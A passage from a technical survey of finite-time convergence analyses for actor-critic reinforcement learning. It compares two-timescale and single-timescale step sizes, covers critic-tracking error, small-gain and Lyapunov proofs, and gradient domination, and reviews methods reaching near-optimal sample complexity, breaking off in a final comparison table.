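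**How far the critic lags behind.** At each step the critic moves a fraction of about λα of the way towards its target ω*(θ). Two effects keep it from arriving. Noise adds about α² to the squared error per step, and since the critic removes only a fraction λα of that error per step, the noise settles at a level of order α. Meanwhile the actor moves by a distance of order β. Wu and colleagues show that ω*(θ) is a Lipschitz function of θ, so the target also moves by at most order β, and the critic trails it by about β/α. Leaving out constants,

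E‖ω − ω*(θ)‖² ≈ α + (β/α)².

Now let the actor's step size be t^(−a) and the critic's t^(−b), with b < a. Inserting these into the biased-gradient bound gives an average squared gradient of order

t^(−(1−a)) + t^(−b) + t^(−2(a−b)).

The first term is the actor's progress, the second is noise in the critic, and the third is the critic's lag. (The actor's own noise adds t^(−a), which is smaller than t^(−b).) The slowest-decaying term determines the rate, so the best choice makes all three exponents equal. Solving 1 − a = b = 2(a − b) gives a = 3/5 and b = 2/5. Every term then decays like t^(−2/5), and the sample complexity is ε^(−5/2). The theorem of Wu and colleagues has the same three exponents and solution, with additional logarithms.

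| a (actor) | b (critic) | 1 − a | 2(a − b) | Rate | Sample complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | t^(−1/3) | ε⁻³ |
| 3/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | t^(−2/5) | ε^(−5/2) |
| 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | t^(−1/4) | ε⁻⁴ |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | none | none |

The critic cannot track its target closely enough with a = 1/2, the best choice for SGD, while a = 3/4 makes tracking easy but leaves the actor with too little progress. *A Two-Timescale Framework for Bilevel Optimization* uses the exponents 3/4 and 1/2 with a different actor update, and its bound on the critic's error decays like t^(−1/2), matching the formula above. In the last row, where the two step sizes stay in constant proportion, this argument gives no guarantee because it assumes that every actor step moves the target by the largest possible amount. Single-timescale analyses need a finer estimate.

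At ε = 0.01, with constants set to one, the two-timescale method needs 100,000 transitions. By the end, the actor's step size is 0.001 and the critic's is 0.01, so the critic trails its target by about 0.1 and its squared error is 0.01. The nested-loop method needs 60,000 transitions for the same accuracy. At ε = 0.0001, the two-timescale method needs 10 billion and the nested-loop method about 1.1 billion.

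Successive states in a single trajectory are correlated, and here the policy also changes with every transition, so the trajectory never settles into the long-run distribution of any one policy. Wu and colleagues handle this by comparing the real trajectory with an imaginary one that branches off τ steps earlier and keeps the policy fixed from then on. The imaginary trajectory approaches its long-run distribution exponentially fast, so a τ of order log t is enough. The real policy can change only slightly in so few steps, so the two trajectories stay close, and the comparison adds only logarithmic factors to the bound.

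Wu and colleagues attribute the large gap between their rate and ε⁻⁴ to the earlier methods restarting the critic, which discards what the critic has learned about very similar policies. This can be only part of the explanation, because Xu and colleagues also restart the critic before every actor step, and their bound is better than both. Within the biased-gradient bound, single-sample actor steps and the looser treatment of the bias are enough to account for the two extra powers of 1/ε.

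The two results also differ in their error floors. Wu and colleagues' floor is proportional to the critic's root mean squared approximation error, and Xu and colleagues' is proportional to the mean squared approximation error. If the root mean squared error is 0.1, the floors are of order 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. Wu and colleagues' bound would then not guarantee a squared gradient norm of ε = 0.01, however many samples were used.

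### A guarantee for the rest of the run

The bounds so far limit the expected value of an average over the run, so a run could still reach a good policy and later drift away from it. Panda and Bhatnagar (2026), in *A Concentration Bound for Two-Timescale Actor-Critic Algorithm*, address this with a bound that holds simultaneously at all times after some step n₀. They study nearly the same average-reward algorithm as Wu and colleagues, but also confine the policy parameters to a bounded set.

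With a = 1 and b = 1/2, their result states that, with probability at least 1 − Λ₁ − Λ₂, the distance between θ_k and the optimal parameters θ* is at most of order

n₀^(3/4)/(k√Λ₂) + n₀^(−1/4)(log^(1/4)(1/Λ₁) + 1)

for every k ≥ n₀, if n₀ is large enough. The first term fades as the run continues. The second does not depend on k, so the bound describes a region that the actor enters and does not leave. Halving the radius of the region requires n₀ to be 16 times as large.

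The result assumes that the average reward is a strongly concave function of the policy parameters, so it does not improve on ε^(−5/2) for general problems. A strongly concave function has a single peak and no other stationary points, whereas the return is generally non-concave. The choice a = 1 also depends on this assumption, because the progress term t^(−(1−a)) in the general bound would not shrink. For a smooth, strongly concave objective, a distance of order n₀^(−1/4) means a squared gradient of order n₀^(−1/2), so reducing it to ε takes about ε⁻² steps. SGD with unbiased gradients needs only about ε⁻¹ steps on such problems.

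The theorem also requires the rewards and scores to be small relative to the curvature of the objective. Its bound has a floor, omitted from the simplified rate above, that depends on the critic approximation error and on how fast the states mix. In experiments on standard test problems (CartPole, FrozenLake and Blackjack), Panda and Bhatnagar found that the distance to θ* fell steadily over ten runs. They had no independent way to find θ*, so they approximated it by running the same algorithm for much longer. The experiments therefore show that the parameters settle, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

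## Actor-critic with step sizes in constant proportion

Olshevsky and Gharesifard observe that practitioners almost never slow the actor down as the two-timescale analyses require, and usually give the actor and the critic small fixed step sizes instead. The corresponding theoretical method, called single-timescale, updates both at every step and keeps the ratio of their step sizes constant. Over a run of T steps, the critic's step size is α = 1/√T and the actor's is β = c/√T, where the constant c does not depend on the target accuracy. Since 2021, several groups have proved that this method matches SGD's ε⁻² rate, up to logarithmic factors when the data come from a single trajectory.

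### A target that moves with the actor

The critic moves towards ω*(θ), the weights that TD learning would reach if the policy stayed at θ. Each actor step changes θ and so moves this target. The two-timescale argument allows for the worst case, in which the target moves by a distance of order β at every step.

In *Tighter Analysis of Alternating Stochastic Gradient Method for Stochastic Nested Problems*, Chen, Sun and Yin (2021) identify this estimate as the weak point of earlier proofs. It leads to the two-timescale bound of order α + (β/α)² on the critic's squared error. If the ratio β/α is fixed at c, the α term shrinks as the run gets longer, but the second term stays at c². At c = 0.1, with constants set to one, the bound never falls below 0.01, however small the two step sizes are.

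The worst case requires the target to keep moving in the same direction. Take a critic with a single weight, λ = 1, α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. If the target moves right by 0.001 at every step, the critic trails it by 0.1, for a squared error of 0.01. If each move is equally likely to go left or right, the critic's mean squared error is about β²/(2α), or 0.00005. Making both step sizes ten times smaller leaves the error from the steady drift at 0.01 but cuts the error from the random moves to 0.000005.

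The real target moves in both ways, because an actor step has a mean part and a random part. The mean part is β times the true gradient plus the bias that the critic causes. The target's drift per step is therefore at most of order

β(‖∇J(θ)‖ + ‖ω − ω*(θ)‖),

apart from the critic approximation error. This drift fades as the policy approaches a stationary point and the critic becomes accurate. Olshevsky and Gharesifard point out that a small gradient is not enough by itself. Even at a stationary point, an inaccurate critic pushes the actor away and so moves its own target.

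The random part of the actor's step averages out only if the critic's target, ω*, is a smooth function of θ. Suppose there is one policy parameter and ω*(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0, a random step of β in either direction raises the target by β, so the noise causes a drift of order β. If ω*(θ) = θ² instead, the same step raises the target by only β². In general, if the derivative of ω* changes at a bounded rate, the random part shifts the target by only order β² on average. Chen and colleagues call this property hidden smoothness because earlier proofs had used only the weaker fact that ω* is Lipschitz.

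The smoothness of ω* depends on how the long-run distribution of states responds to the policy. Chen and colleagues assume that the derivative of this distribution is Lipschitz in θ, and concede that they cannot justify the assumption. Olshevsky and Gharesifard prove that ω* is smooth for problems with finitely many states and actions, if the policy is smooth enough and the states mix at a uniform rate.

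### The small-gain argument

The two errors now depend on each other, because the gradient is small if the critic is accurate and the critic is accurate if the gradient is small. Olshevsky and Gharesifard resolve this circularity with the small-gain theorem from control theory. The same principle applies to a microphone in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound dies away instead of growing into a howl if each trip around the loop weakens it.

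Let G be the average of E‖∇J(θ)‖² over the run, and Z the average of the critic's expected squared error E‖ω − ω*(θ)‖². The biased-gradient inequality for the actor has the form

G ≤ a + k₁Z,

where a contains the actor's progress and noise terms and the approximation error. With the earlier normalisation, k₁ is 2.

The critic's inequality comes from the drift of the target. If L* is the Lipschitz constant of ω*, the drift raises the squared error at each step by at most about

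2L*β‖ω − ω*‖(‖∇J‖ + ‖ω − ω*‖),

ignoring constants inside the brackets. Since 2xy ≤ x² + y², this is at most a multiple of β‖ω − ω*‖² plus L*β‖∇J‖². TD learning meanwhile lowers the squared error by about 2λα‖ω − ω*‖², which is more than enough to absorb the first part if c is small. Summing over the run and dividing by λα gives

Z ≤ b + k₂G, with k₂ of order cL*/λ,

where b contains the critic's starting error and its noise. Inserting this into the actor's inequality gives G ≤ a + k₁b + k₁k₂G, and therefore

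G ≤ (a + k₁b)/(1 − k₁k₂), if k₁k₂ < 1.

For example, if k₁ = 2, k₂ = 0.25 and a = b = 0.01, then G is at most (0.01 + 0.02)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.06, and Z is at most 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.025. If k₂ were 0.5, k₁k₂ would equal 1 and both inequalities would hold for arbitrarily large G, so the argument would not prove convergence, although the method might still converge.

The actor's step size affects k₂ but not k₁, so a small enough ratio c always brings k₁k₂ below 1. Making c smaller than necessary also has a cost, because the actor's progress term is proportional to 1/c. To see the trade-off, suppose that k₁ = 2, k₂ = 2.5c, a = 1/(c√T) and b = 1/√T:

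| Ratio c | k₁k₂ | Bound on G | Steps until the bound reaches 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 107/√T | 115 million |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 29/√T | 8.6 million |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 24/√T | 5.8 million |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 35/√T | 12 million |
| 0.19 | 0.95 | 145/√T | 211 million |
| 0.2 | 1 | none | none |

Every step-size ratio below 0.2 gives a bound of order 1/√T, and so a sample complexity of order ε⁻². The ratio affects only the constant in the bound, though the effect is large near 0.2. Two-timescale methods must reduce the ratio as the accuracy target tightens, which raises their sample complexity to ε^(−5/2).

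Olshevsky and Gharesifard's actual proof needs a nonlinear version of the small-gain theorem. The curvature of ω* and the approximation error both contribute terms proportional to ‖ω − ω*‖, without the square. The critic's inequality then becomes Z ≤ b + q√Z + k₂G for some constant q. They show that

Z ≤ (2b + q² + 2k₂a)/(1 − 2k₁k₂), if 2k₁k₂ < 1.

The condition is twice as strict as in the linear case. The example with k₁k₂ = 0.5 just fails it, but any smaller step ratio would satisfy it.

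Their theorem uses step sizes α = 1/√t and β = c/√t at step t, so the user does not have to choose the run length in advance. For SGD, such a schedule adds a logarithmic factor to the bound on the average over the whole run. They avoid this factor by averaging over only the second half, where the step sizes change by a factor of at most √2.

### A Lyapunov function for both errors

Chen and colleagues had reached the ε⁻² rate a year earlier with a Lyapunov function, a single quantity that decreases on average apart from small noise terms. For actor-critic, it has the form

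V = J* − J(θ) + w‖ω − ω*(θ)‖²,

where J* is the best achievable return and w > 0 is a fixed weight.

Their proof makes use of a term that the usual SGD argument discards. Let m be the mean direction of the actor's step and ‖m − ∇J‖ its bias. For β ≤ 1/(2L), the expected increase in J is at least

(β/2)‖∇J‖² + (β/4)‖m‖² − (β/2)‖m − ∇J‖² − Lβ²σ²/2.

The term (β/4)‖m‖² measures the extra progress when the actor takes a large mean step. Such a step also moves the critic's target by up to L*β‖m‖. With a suitable weight w, the actor's extra progress offsets the resulting increase in the critic's error. The critic's progress, of order α‖ω − ω*‖², offsets the actor's bias if c is small. V therefore falls by at least (β/2)‖∇J‖² per step, apart from noise of order α² + β² and the approximation error. Summing over the run gives the 1/√T rate, as for SGD.

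They developed this argument for a wider class of nested problems, in which the function to minimise depends on the solution of an inner problem and the algorithm takes SGD steps on both problems at once. Min-max problems are one example. Actor-critic is another, with the policy as the outer variable and the critic's weights as the inner one.

Chen and Zhao, in *Finite-Time Analysis of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (2023), object that this framework cannot show that the critic converges. This seems too strong, because the general theorem of Chen and colleagues bounds the error of the inner variable. Their actor-critic theorem bounds only the gradient, but inserting that bound into Z ≤ b + k₂G gives a bound for the critic too.

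### Three errors on one trajectory

Both earlier proofs assume independent samples, one for the actor and another for the critic at each step, which take additional transitions to produce. Chen and Zhao remove this assumption. They study essentially the average-reward algorithm of Wu and colleagues with proportional step sizes, and use each transition of a single trajectory for all the updates at that step. They also allow infinitely many states, but must then assume the smoothness of the long-run distribution, as Chen and colleagues did.

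The average-reward setting adds a third error, because the algorithm also has to estimate the average reward. Let Y be the mean squared error of that estimate over the run, and let e stand for terms of order log²T/√T plus the approximation error. The corrected preprint, *Finite-time analysis of single-timescale actor-critic* (first posted in 2022), derives three inequalities:

Y ≤ e + l₁√(YG),

Z ≤ e + l₂√(YZ) + l₃√(Z(2Y + 8Z)) + l₄√(ZG),

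G ≤ e + l₅√(G(2Y + 8Z)).

The approximation error does not enter the inequality for Y. The coefficient l₂ is 2/λ, since an error in the reward estimate shifts every TD error and the critic can amplify that shift by up to 1/λ. The coefficient l₅ is the largest possible length of a score. The coefficients l₁, l₃ and l₄ are proportional to c, while l₂ and l₅ do not depend on it.

Errors in the reward estimate affect the critic and the actor, and critic errors affect the actor. These effects can feed back to the reward estimate or the critic only through policy changes, whose size depends on c. A small enough c therefore weakens every feedback loop, and all three errors fall at a rate of log²T/√T towards the floor set by the approximation error.

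The conference version of the paper omitted the term l₄√(ZG), which represents the drift of the critic's target along the true gradient. The preprint credits Amrit Singh Bedi with finding a bug in the critic part of the proof. The corrected proof needs a stricter condition on c but reaches the same rate.

The theorems also differ in their error floors. Chen and Zhao, Wu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all state a floor proportional to the critic's root mean squared approximation error. Olshevsky and Gharesifard's floor is proportional to the square of the mean absolute error.

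### How correlated samples add logarithms

To bound the bias from correlated samples, Chen and Zhao use the same device as Wu and colleagues, an imaginary trajectory that branches off τ steps earlier and keeps the old policy. They make four replacements:

- They replace the current policy with the policy from τ steps earlier. It has changed by at most order τβ since then.
- They replace the current critic weights and reward estimate with their values from τ steps earlier, at a cost of order τα.
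- They replace the real trajectory with the imaginary one. After k steps the real policy differs from the old one by order kβ, and over τ steps these differences add up to order τ²β.
- They replace the last state of the imaginary trajectory with a draw from the old policy's long-run distribution. If the states mix at rate ρ, the error is of order ρ^τ.

After these replacements the bias is zero, because the policy and the weights were fixed before the draw. Choosing τ of order log T makes ρ^τ about 1/√T. The largest remaining error is then τ²β, which is of order log²T/√T. Setting this equal to ε gives a sample complexity of order ε⁻²log⁴(1/ε), or ε⁻² without the logarithmic factor if the samples are independent.

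These factors can be large in practice. Suppose that ρ = 0.9 and the bound is exactly τ²/√T, where τ is the smallest integer with ρ^(τ−1) ≤ 1/√T. The bound then reaches 0.01 after almost 4 trillion steps, with τ = 139, while a bound of 1/√T reaches it after 10,000.

Much of this increase probably comes from the proof. The effect of the policy used k steps ago on the current state decays like ρ^k, but the third replacement includes all τ steps at full weight. Accounting for this decay would suggest replacing τ² with a factor of order 1/(1 − ρ)², which is 100 in this example and would bring the number of steps to 100 million.

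### Several agents without a central critic

*Finite-Time Analysis of Fully Decentralized Single-Timescale Actor-Critic* (Luo and Li, 2022) extends the single-timescale approach to several agents that share an environment. Each agent observes only its own reward, but the goal is to maximise the average reward over all agents. Every agent has its own actor and critic, and exchanges estimates with its neighbours in a communication network. Actors, critics and reward estimators all use step sizes of the same order.

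Decentralisation adds one more error, the disagreement between the agents' critics. Each round of averaging with neighbours shrinks this disagreement by a constant factor, and each TD update adds at most order α to it. If every round halves the disagreement and every update then adds α, it never exceeds about 2α. With α = 1/√T, the square of this bound is 4/T, which is negligible next to 1/√T.

Luo and Li prove a sample complexity of Õ(ε⁻²) on a single trajectory, and O(ε⁻²) with independent samples. Their proof also relies on the smoothness of ω*. Chen and Zhao cite Luo and Li's paper for this smoothness result but leave the paper out of their comparison of single-timescale methods.

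### Dependence on the critic's condition number

The bounds share an exponent of ε but differ in how they depend on the critic. Olshevsky and Gharesifard measure this with the critic's condition number μ, which is 2λ in the earlier notation. Their step-size condition requires c to be of order μ, so the actor's progress term is of order 1/(μ√T) and the sample complexity is of order μ⁻²ε⁻². They compare this with the nested-loop bound of Xu and colleagues and the bound of Chen and colleagues, treating all other constants as fixed:

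| Analysis | Method of proof | Samples | Dependence on μ | Factor at μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Critic refitted for each policy | Correlated, with restarts | μ⁻³ | 1 million |
| Chen and colleagues | Lyapunov function | Independent | μ⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Olshevsky and Gharesifard | Small-gain theorem | Independent | μ⁻² | 10,000 |
| Chen and Zhao | Three coupled errors | One trajectory | μ⁻⁴ or worse | At least 100 million |

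Chen and Zhao do not state the dependence on μ. The last row follows from their condition on c, which contains the product l₁l₂². Since l₂ = 2/λ, c can be at most of order μ², so the progress term is at least of order 1/(μ²√T).

Olshevsky and Gharesifard attribute their advantage over Chen and colleagues to the small-gain argument, but conjecture that a suitable Lyapunov function would give the same rate. The simplified Lyapunov argument above supports this conjecture because it also allows c to be of order μ and leads to μ⁻²ε⁻² when the other constants are fixed. The factor μ⁻⁴ therefore seems to come from the details of the published proof rather than from the algorithm or the use of a Lyapunov function.

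The comparison with the nested loop is less certain, because L* can grow as μ shrinks. The target is ω* = −A⁻¹b, where A is the matrix of the average TD update and b is here the average product of reward and features. A small μ makes A⁻¹ large and sensitive to changes in the policy. Chen and colleagues' bound on L* grows like μ⁻². Olshevsky and Gharesifard's condition requires c to be of order μ/L*, so using this bound reduces c to order μ³. The sample complexity then rises to order μ⁻⁶ε⁻², where the factor μ⁻⁶ is 10¹² at μ = 0.01.

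The bound on L* may be pessimistic for many problems. But the nested-loop method fits a new critic for each policy, so the critic's target stays fixed during each fit and L* does not enter the method's bound. The single-timescale bound has a better dependence on μ only if the critic's target changes little when the policy changes.

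## From a stationary policy to a near-optimal one

The single-timescale bounds guarantee a small gradient, but, as the two-action example showed, a policy with a small gradient can still be poor. A user who wants a return within ε_opt of the best one needs a different guarantee, and the literature has a second ε⁻² for it. In problems with finitely many states and actions, about ε_opt⁻² transitions are enough, and no method can improve on that exponent. Actor-critic methods that update the actor and the critic together took until 2026 to reach it. (In this section J is again the full discounted return, without the factor 1 − γ.)

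### Weak gradient domination

The link between the two goals is a lemma that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. It states that, for tabular softmax policies,

J* − J(θ) ≤ C‖∇J(θ)‖, with C = M√S/c.

Here S is the number of states, and c is the smallest probability that the policy gives to the optimal action in any state. The mismatch coefficient M is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often an optimal policy visits a state to how often the current policy does, with a visit at time t weighted by γ^t.

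This is a weak form of gradient domination because it bounds the gap by the gradient norm, whereas the PL inequality bounds the gap by the squared norm. With constants set to one, a gap of 0.01 implies a gradient norm of at least 0.1 under the PL inequality but only at least 0.01 under the weak form.

With a single state, the derivative of J with respect to the parameter of action a is π(a)(r(a) − J). For the best action a*, this equals π(a*)(J* − J). The gradient's norm is at least as large as any of its entries, so J* − J ≤ ‖∇J‖/π(a*), which gives C = 1/π(a*).

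The dependence on π(a*) is unavoidable. Mei and colleagues give an example with three actions whose rewards are 5, 4 and 4. If the policy picks them with probabilities 0.002, 0.498 and 0.5, the gap is 0.998, but the gradient norm is only about 0.0024. The gradient is small because the policy almost always picks one of the last two actions, which have equal rewards.

The constant C can be very large. With 100 states, uniformly random starting states and γ = 0.99, M can be as large as 10,000, and if c is 0.01, C is then 10 million. If some state can never be the starting state, M may be infinite, and gradient ascent can converge to a suboptimal policy.

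The probability c also changes during the run. Mei and colleagues proved that, with exact gradients, it stays above a positive level that depends on the starting policy. They ran exact gradient ascent on three actions with rewards 1, 0.9 and 0.1. When the starting probabilities were 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When they swapped the first two starting probabilities, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

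A uniform starting policy avoids this problem when there is one state and the gradients are exact. Mei and colleagues warn that a uniform start is not enough when gradients are noisy, since unlucky samples can still drive down the probability of the best action. The actor-critic analyses below nevertheless treat c as a fixed positive constant, and suggest starting from the uniform policy or keeping the parameters bounded. Bounded parameters keep c positive but prevent the policy from becoming deterministic, as an optimal policy often is.

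Mei and colleagues strengthen the inequality to its squared form by adding to the objective a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. With exact gradients, the gap then shrinks geometrically, whereas without the bonus it shrinks no faster than 1/k after k steps. But the faster rate applies to the gap on the modified objective, whose best policy differs from that of the original. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) proves related inequalities for other ways of turning parameters into probabilities.

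### From ε_opt⁻⁴ to ε_opt⁻³

The simplest way to use the lemma is to apply it after the run. A policy with E‖∇J‖² ≤ ε has an expected optimality gap of at most C√ε, so the ε⁻² rate becomes C⁴ε_opt⁻⁴ for a target expected gap of ε_opt.

This wastes information because the SGD proof allows the gradient to stay barely above its target while J climbs to its final level. The lemma rules this out, since a policy far from optimal has a large gradient and improves quickly.

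To take advantage of this, put the lemma inside the one-step inequality. Let h_k be the expected gap at step k, and suppose first that the gradient estimates are unbiased with variance at most σ². Since E‖∇J‖² is at least h_k²/C²,

h_{k+1} ≤ h_k − ηh_k²/(2C²) + Lη²σ²/2.

Progress and noise balance at h = Cσ√(Lη), and the bound cannot fall below this floor. Getting down to ε_opt thus forces η to be of order ε_opt². With η = ε_opt²/(2C²Lσ²), the noise cancels at most half of the progress as long as h_k is above ε_opt, so each step lowers h_k by at least ηh_k²/(4C²). It follows that 1/h_k grows by at least η/(4C²) per step, and the gap reaches ε_opt after at most

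4C²/(ηε_opt) = 8C⁴Lσ²/ε_opt³

steps. Substitution after the run gives 8C⁴ΔLσ²/ε_opt⁴, which is larger by a factor of Δ/ε_opt. With constants set to one and ε_opt = 0.01, the two counts are 8 million and 800 million. About half of the 8 million steps go into reducing the gap from 0.02 to 0.01.

Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Single-Timescale Actor-Critic*, carried this argument over to a method with a learned critic. Their critic is a table of Q-values, and each step uses one fresh transition for both updates. If z_k is the critic's root mean squared error, they track the sum x_k = h_k + z_k² and show that

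x_{k+1} ≤ x_k − c₁ηx_k² + c₂η²

for positive constants c₁ and c₂, provided that the critic's step size is a large enough multiple of the actor's. This has the same form as the inequality for h_k, so it gives the same ε_opt⁻³ rate.

The step size can be chosen without a target accuracy. The best step size at iteration k is proportional to x_k². With this choice, x_k falls by an amount of order x_k⁴ per step, so x_k is proportional to k^(−1/3) and the step size is proportional to k^(−2/3). The usual step size for finding a stationary point decays more slowly, as k^(−1/2).

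In simulations on small random decision processes, Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues found that slower schedules such as k^(−1/2) were ahead at first, but k^(−2/3) eventually overtook them. A schedule of 1/k did worst. For simplicity, they sampled states and actions uniformly, although the theorem requires sampling them in proportion to how often the policy visits them.

The bound on the critic is weaker than in earlier work. Because z_k² is at most x_k, the critic's error falls at least as fast as k^(−1/6), compared with k^(−1/4) in the analysis by Chen and Zhao. The slower rate may come from the proof, which replaces the critic's progress, proportional to z_k², with a smaller quantity proportional to z_k⁴ to obtain a single term in x_k².

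### A less noisy critic

Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues believed that their inequalities could not give a better rate than ε_opt⁻³. In February 2026, Kumar, Dahan and colleagues reached ε_opt⁻² by changing both the inequalities and the critic.

Their first observation is that the actor's noise fades as the policy improves. The actor adds the estimated advantage of the chosen action to that action's parameter. Near an optimal policy, the actions it usually picks have advantages close to zero. In the two-action example with p = 0.99 and an exact critic, the update is 0.01 with probability 0.99 and −0.99 with probability 0.01. Its mean square is 0.0099, about the same size as the gradient itself. In general the mean square is at most of order ‖∇J‖ + z, so it needs no constant bound σ². After some algebra, the actor's inequality becomes

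h_{k+1} ≤ h_k − ηh_k²/(2C²) + 5ηz_k² + c₃η³.

With a perfect critic, the floor would now be of order η instead of √η. The step size could then be of order ε_opt, so the number of steps, 1/(ηε_opt), would be of order ε_opt⁻².

The critic's error therefore limits the rate. Ordinary TD learning leaves a squared error z² of order β, the critic's step size, which this method keeps in constant proportion to η. The inequality requires z² to be of order ε_opt², so β and η would also have to be of order ε_opt², and the rate would again be ε_opt⁻³.

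Kumar, Dahan and colleagues reduce this noise with STORM, which averages many past TD updates and corrects the average as the critic and the policy change. At step k, the average covers a number of updates proportional to k, so its squared error is of order 1/k. With step sizes of order k^(−1/2), the critic's squared error then falls as 1/k and the gap as 1/√k.

STORM's correction compares the TD error of one transition under the current and previous tables. The method needs a buffer because this correction does not account for changes in how often each state and action occurs in the data. The policy moves by about k^(−1/2) per step, so over an averaging window of order k such changes could accumulate to order √k.

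The method therefore stores the most recent transitions, a fixed fraction of all the data, and draws the critic's sample from them. At step one million, the policy's step size is about 0.001. If the buffer holds the latest 10% of the data, or 100,000 transitions, replacing one changes only about 0.00001 of the buffer.

Drawing from the buffer uses no new transitions, but the buffer grows in proportion to the length of the run. Kumar, Dahan and colleagues expect a fixed buffer of moderate size to work in practice, although the theorem does not cover that case. In their simulations with 10 states and 5 actions, the new method consistently beat the 2025 version. The two methods used different step-size schedules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of STORM and the buffer.

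### The exploration assumption

Both methods need independent draws from the current policy's visitation distribution, which gives the discounted frequency of visits to each state. Each draw takes about 1/(1 − γ) transitions. The exploration assumption is a more serious restriction. It requires a single constant λ > 0 that limits how slowly the critic learns under every policy.

This assumption, like those behind earlier actor-critic bounds, conflicts with an actor that approaches a deterministic policy. TD learning can correct the table's entry for a state and action only when that pair occurs, so λ is at most the frequency of the rarest pair. In the two-action example, the gap equals the probability of the worse action, so a gap of 0.01 means λ is at most 0.01. If the gap falls like 1/√k, older data in the buffer would raise the rarest pair's frequency only by a constant factor.

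Hamza and Chen also point out that tabular problems do not satisfy the exploration assumptions behind these two results. If λ shrinks with ε_opt, the constants in both bounds grow, so neither proof establishes its stated rate for a run that converges to a deterministic policy.

### Learning from a separate policy

Hamza and Chen avoid the conflict by separating exploration from the policy being improved. A fixed behaviour policy that gives every action a positive probability generates one continuing trajectory. The method is off-policy, meaning it learns about one policy from data that another collected.

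The only assumption about the environment is that some policy makes the chain of states irreducible, so that it can get from any state to any other. The algorithm never has to find or run that policy, because any behaviour policy that tries every action then makes the chain irreducible too. The assumption is also necessary for any algorithm to generate a single trajectory that visits every state infinitely often.

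At each transition, the critic makes one TD update towards the Q-values of the current target policy. The actor then moves a small fraction ω of the way towards an improved policy:

π_{t+1} = (1 − ω)π_t + ωπ̃_t.

The improved policy π̃_t can be the greedy one, which picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value in each state. This choice gives an incremental form of policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between evaluating a policy and acting greedily on the result. π̃_t can also come from a softmax or natural-gradient update.

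Unlike a gradient step, a step towards the greedy policy removes a fixed fraction of the gap. In the two-action example with an exact critic, it reduces the gap from 1 − p to (1 − ω)(1 − p). A small gradient step reduces it by about ηp²(1 − p)², which is very little when p is near zero or one:

| Probability p of the better action | Gap | Reduction, greedy step | Reduction, gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|
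| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99ω | 0.0001η |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5ω | 0.06η |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01ω | 0.0001η |

**The paired inequalities.** Let V be the squared gap, measured at the state and action where it is largest, and let W be half the critic's squared error in a suitably weighted norm. The weights matter because off-policy TD learning need not reduce the ordinary Euclidean error, even on average. Hamza and Chen show that one weighted norm works for every target policy. Leaving out the error from updates that are not fully greedy, their two inequalities have the form

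V_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ω(1 − γ))V_t + κωW_t,

W_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αλ′)W_t + ½ω(1 − γ)V_t + noise of order α²,

where α is the critic's step size and κ and λ′ are positive constants. All quantities are expected values. The last term also contains a factor for the mixing time, which grows like log(1/α).

Each error feeds into the other, as in the small-gain argument, and the proof adds the two inequalities. The actor's error contributes ½ω(1 − γ)V to the critic's inequality but shrinks by twice that amount in its own. The critic's error contributes κωW to the actor's inequality and shrinks by αλ′W, which is larger if the ratio ω/α is small enough. Hamza and Chen call this property cross-domination. The result is

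V_{t+1} + W_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ½ω(1 − γ))(V_t + W_t) + noise of order α².

The noise leaves V at order α, so α must be of order ε_opt², as in the ε_opt⁻³ argument. But V now shrinks by a constant factor about every 1/α steps, so the run takes about (1/α)log(1/ε_opt) steps instead of 1/(αε_opt). This saves a factor of 1/ε_opt, up to logarithms, without variance reduction or a buffer. Step sizes proportional to 1/t give Õ(ε_opt⁻²), and the guarantee applies to the last policy of the run.

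The method has drawbacks of its own. The agent follows the behaviour policy throughout training, so it collects no more reward at the end than at the beginning. The constants are also huge. With 10 states, 2 actions, γ = 0.9 and a behaviour policy that visits all pairs equally often, the better of the two versions multiplies ε_opt⁻² by about 6 × 10²¹, before the factor for mixing. Hamza and Chen accept that this dependence is probably far from optimal.

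### Natural gradients and average rewards

Natural actor-critic methods also speed up learning when the policy rarely chooses the best action. They multiply the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher matrix F = E[∇log π (∇log π)ᵀ], which measures how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. With a tabular softmax policy and an exact critic, the update multiplies each action's probability by exp(Q(s, a)/τ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller τ means a larger step.

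In the two-action example with τ = 1, each update multiplies the odds of the better action by e. Raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.5 takes about 9 updates. Ordinary gradient ascent with a small step size η takes about 10,000/η updates, because the derivative is nearly zero at the start.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues gave a bound of ε_opt⁻³log(1/ε_opt) for a nested-loop natural actor-critic method, improving on an earlier ε_opt⁻⁴. The bound allows general policies and a critic with features, so the return comes within ε_opt plus an approximation error of the optimum. The result is also open to the objection about adjustable error floors. Hamza and Chen cite later nested-loop methods that reach Õ(ε_opt⁻²).

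Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues cite a 2024 natural actor-critic method by Ganesh, Mondal and Aggarwal that also reaches ε_opt⁻² for the long-run average reward. Kumar and colleagues object that inverting F can take a lot of computation, and that the inverse does not always exist.

A method's sample count can also understate its computation. Kumar, Agrawal and colleagues describe a nested-loop method by Gaur and others that needs ε_opt⁻³ new samples but reuses them, making ε_opt⁻⁵ updates in total. At ε_opt = 0.01, ignoring constants, that means a million transitions and ten billion updates.

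| Method | Transitions for a gap of ε_opt | Data | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary-point bound plus the lemma | ε_opt⁻⁴ | Independent or one trajectory | c and λ stay positive |
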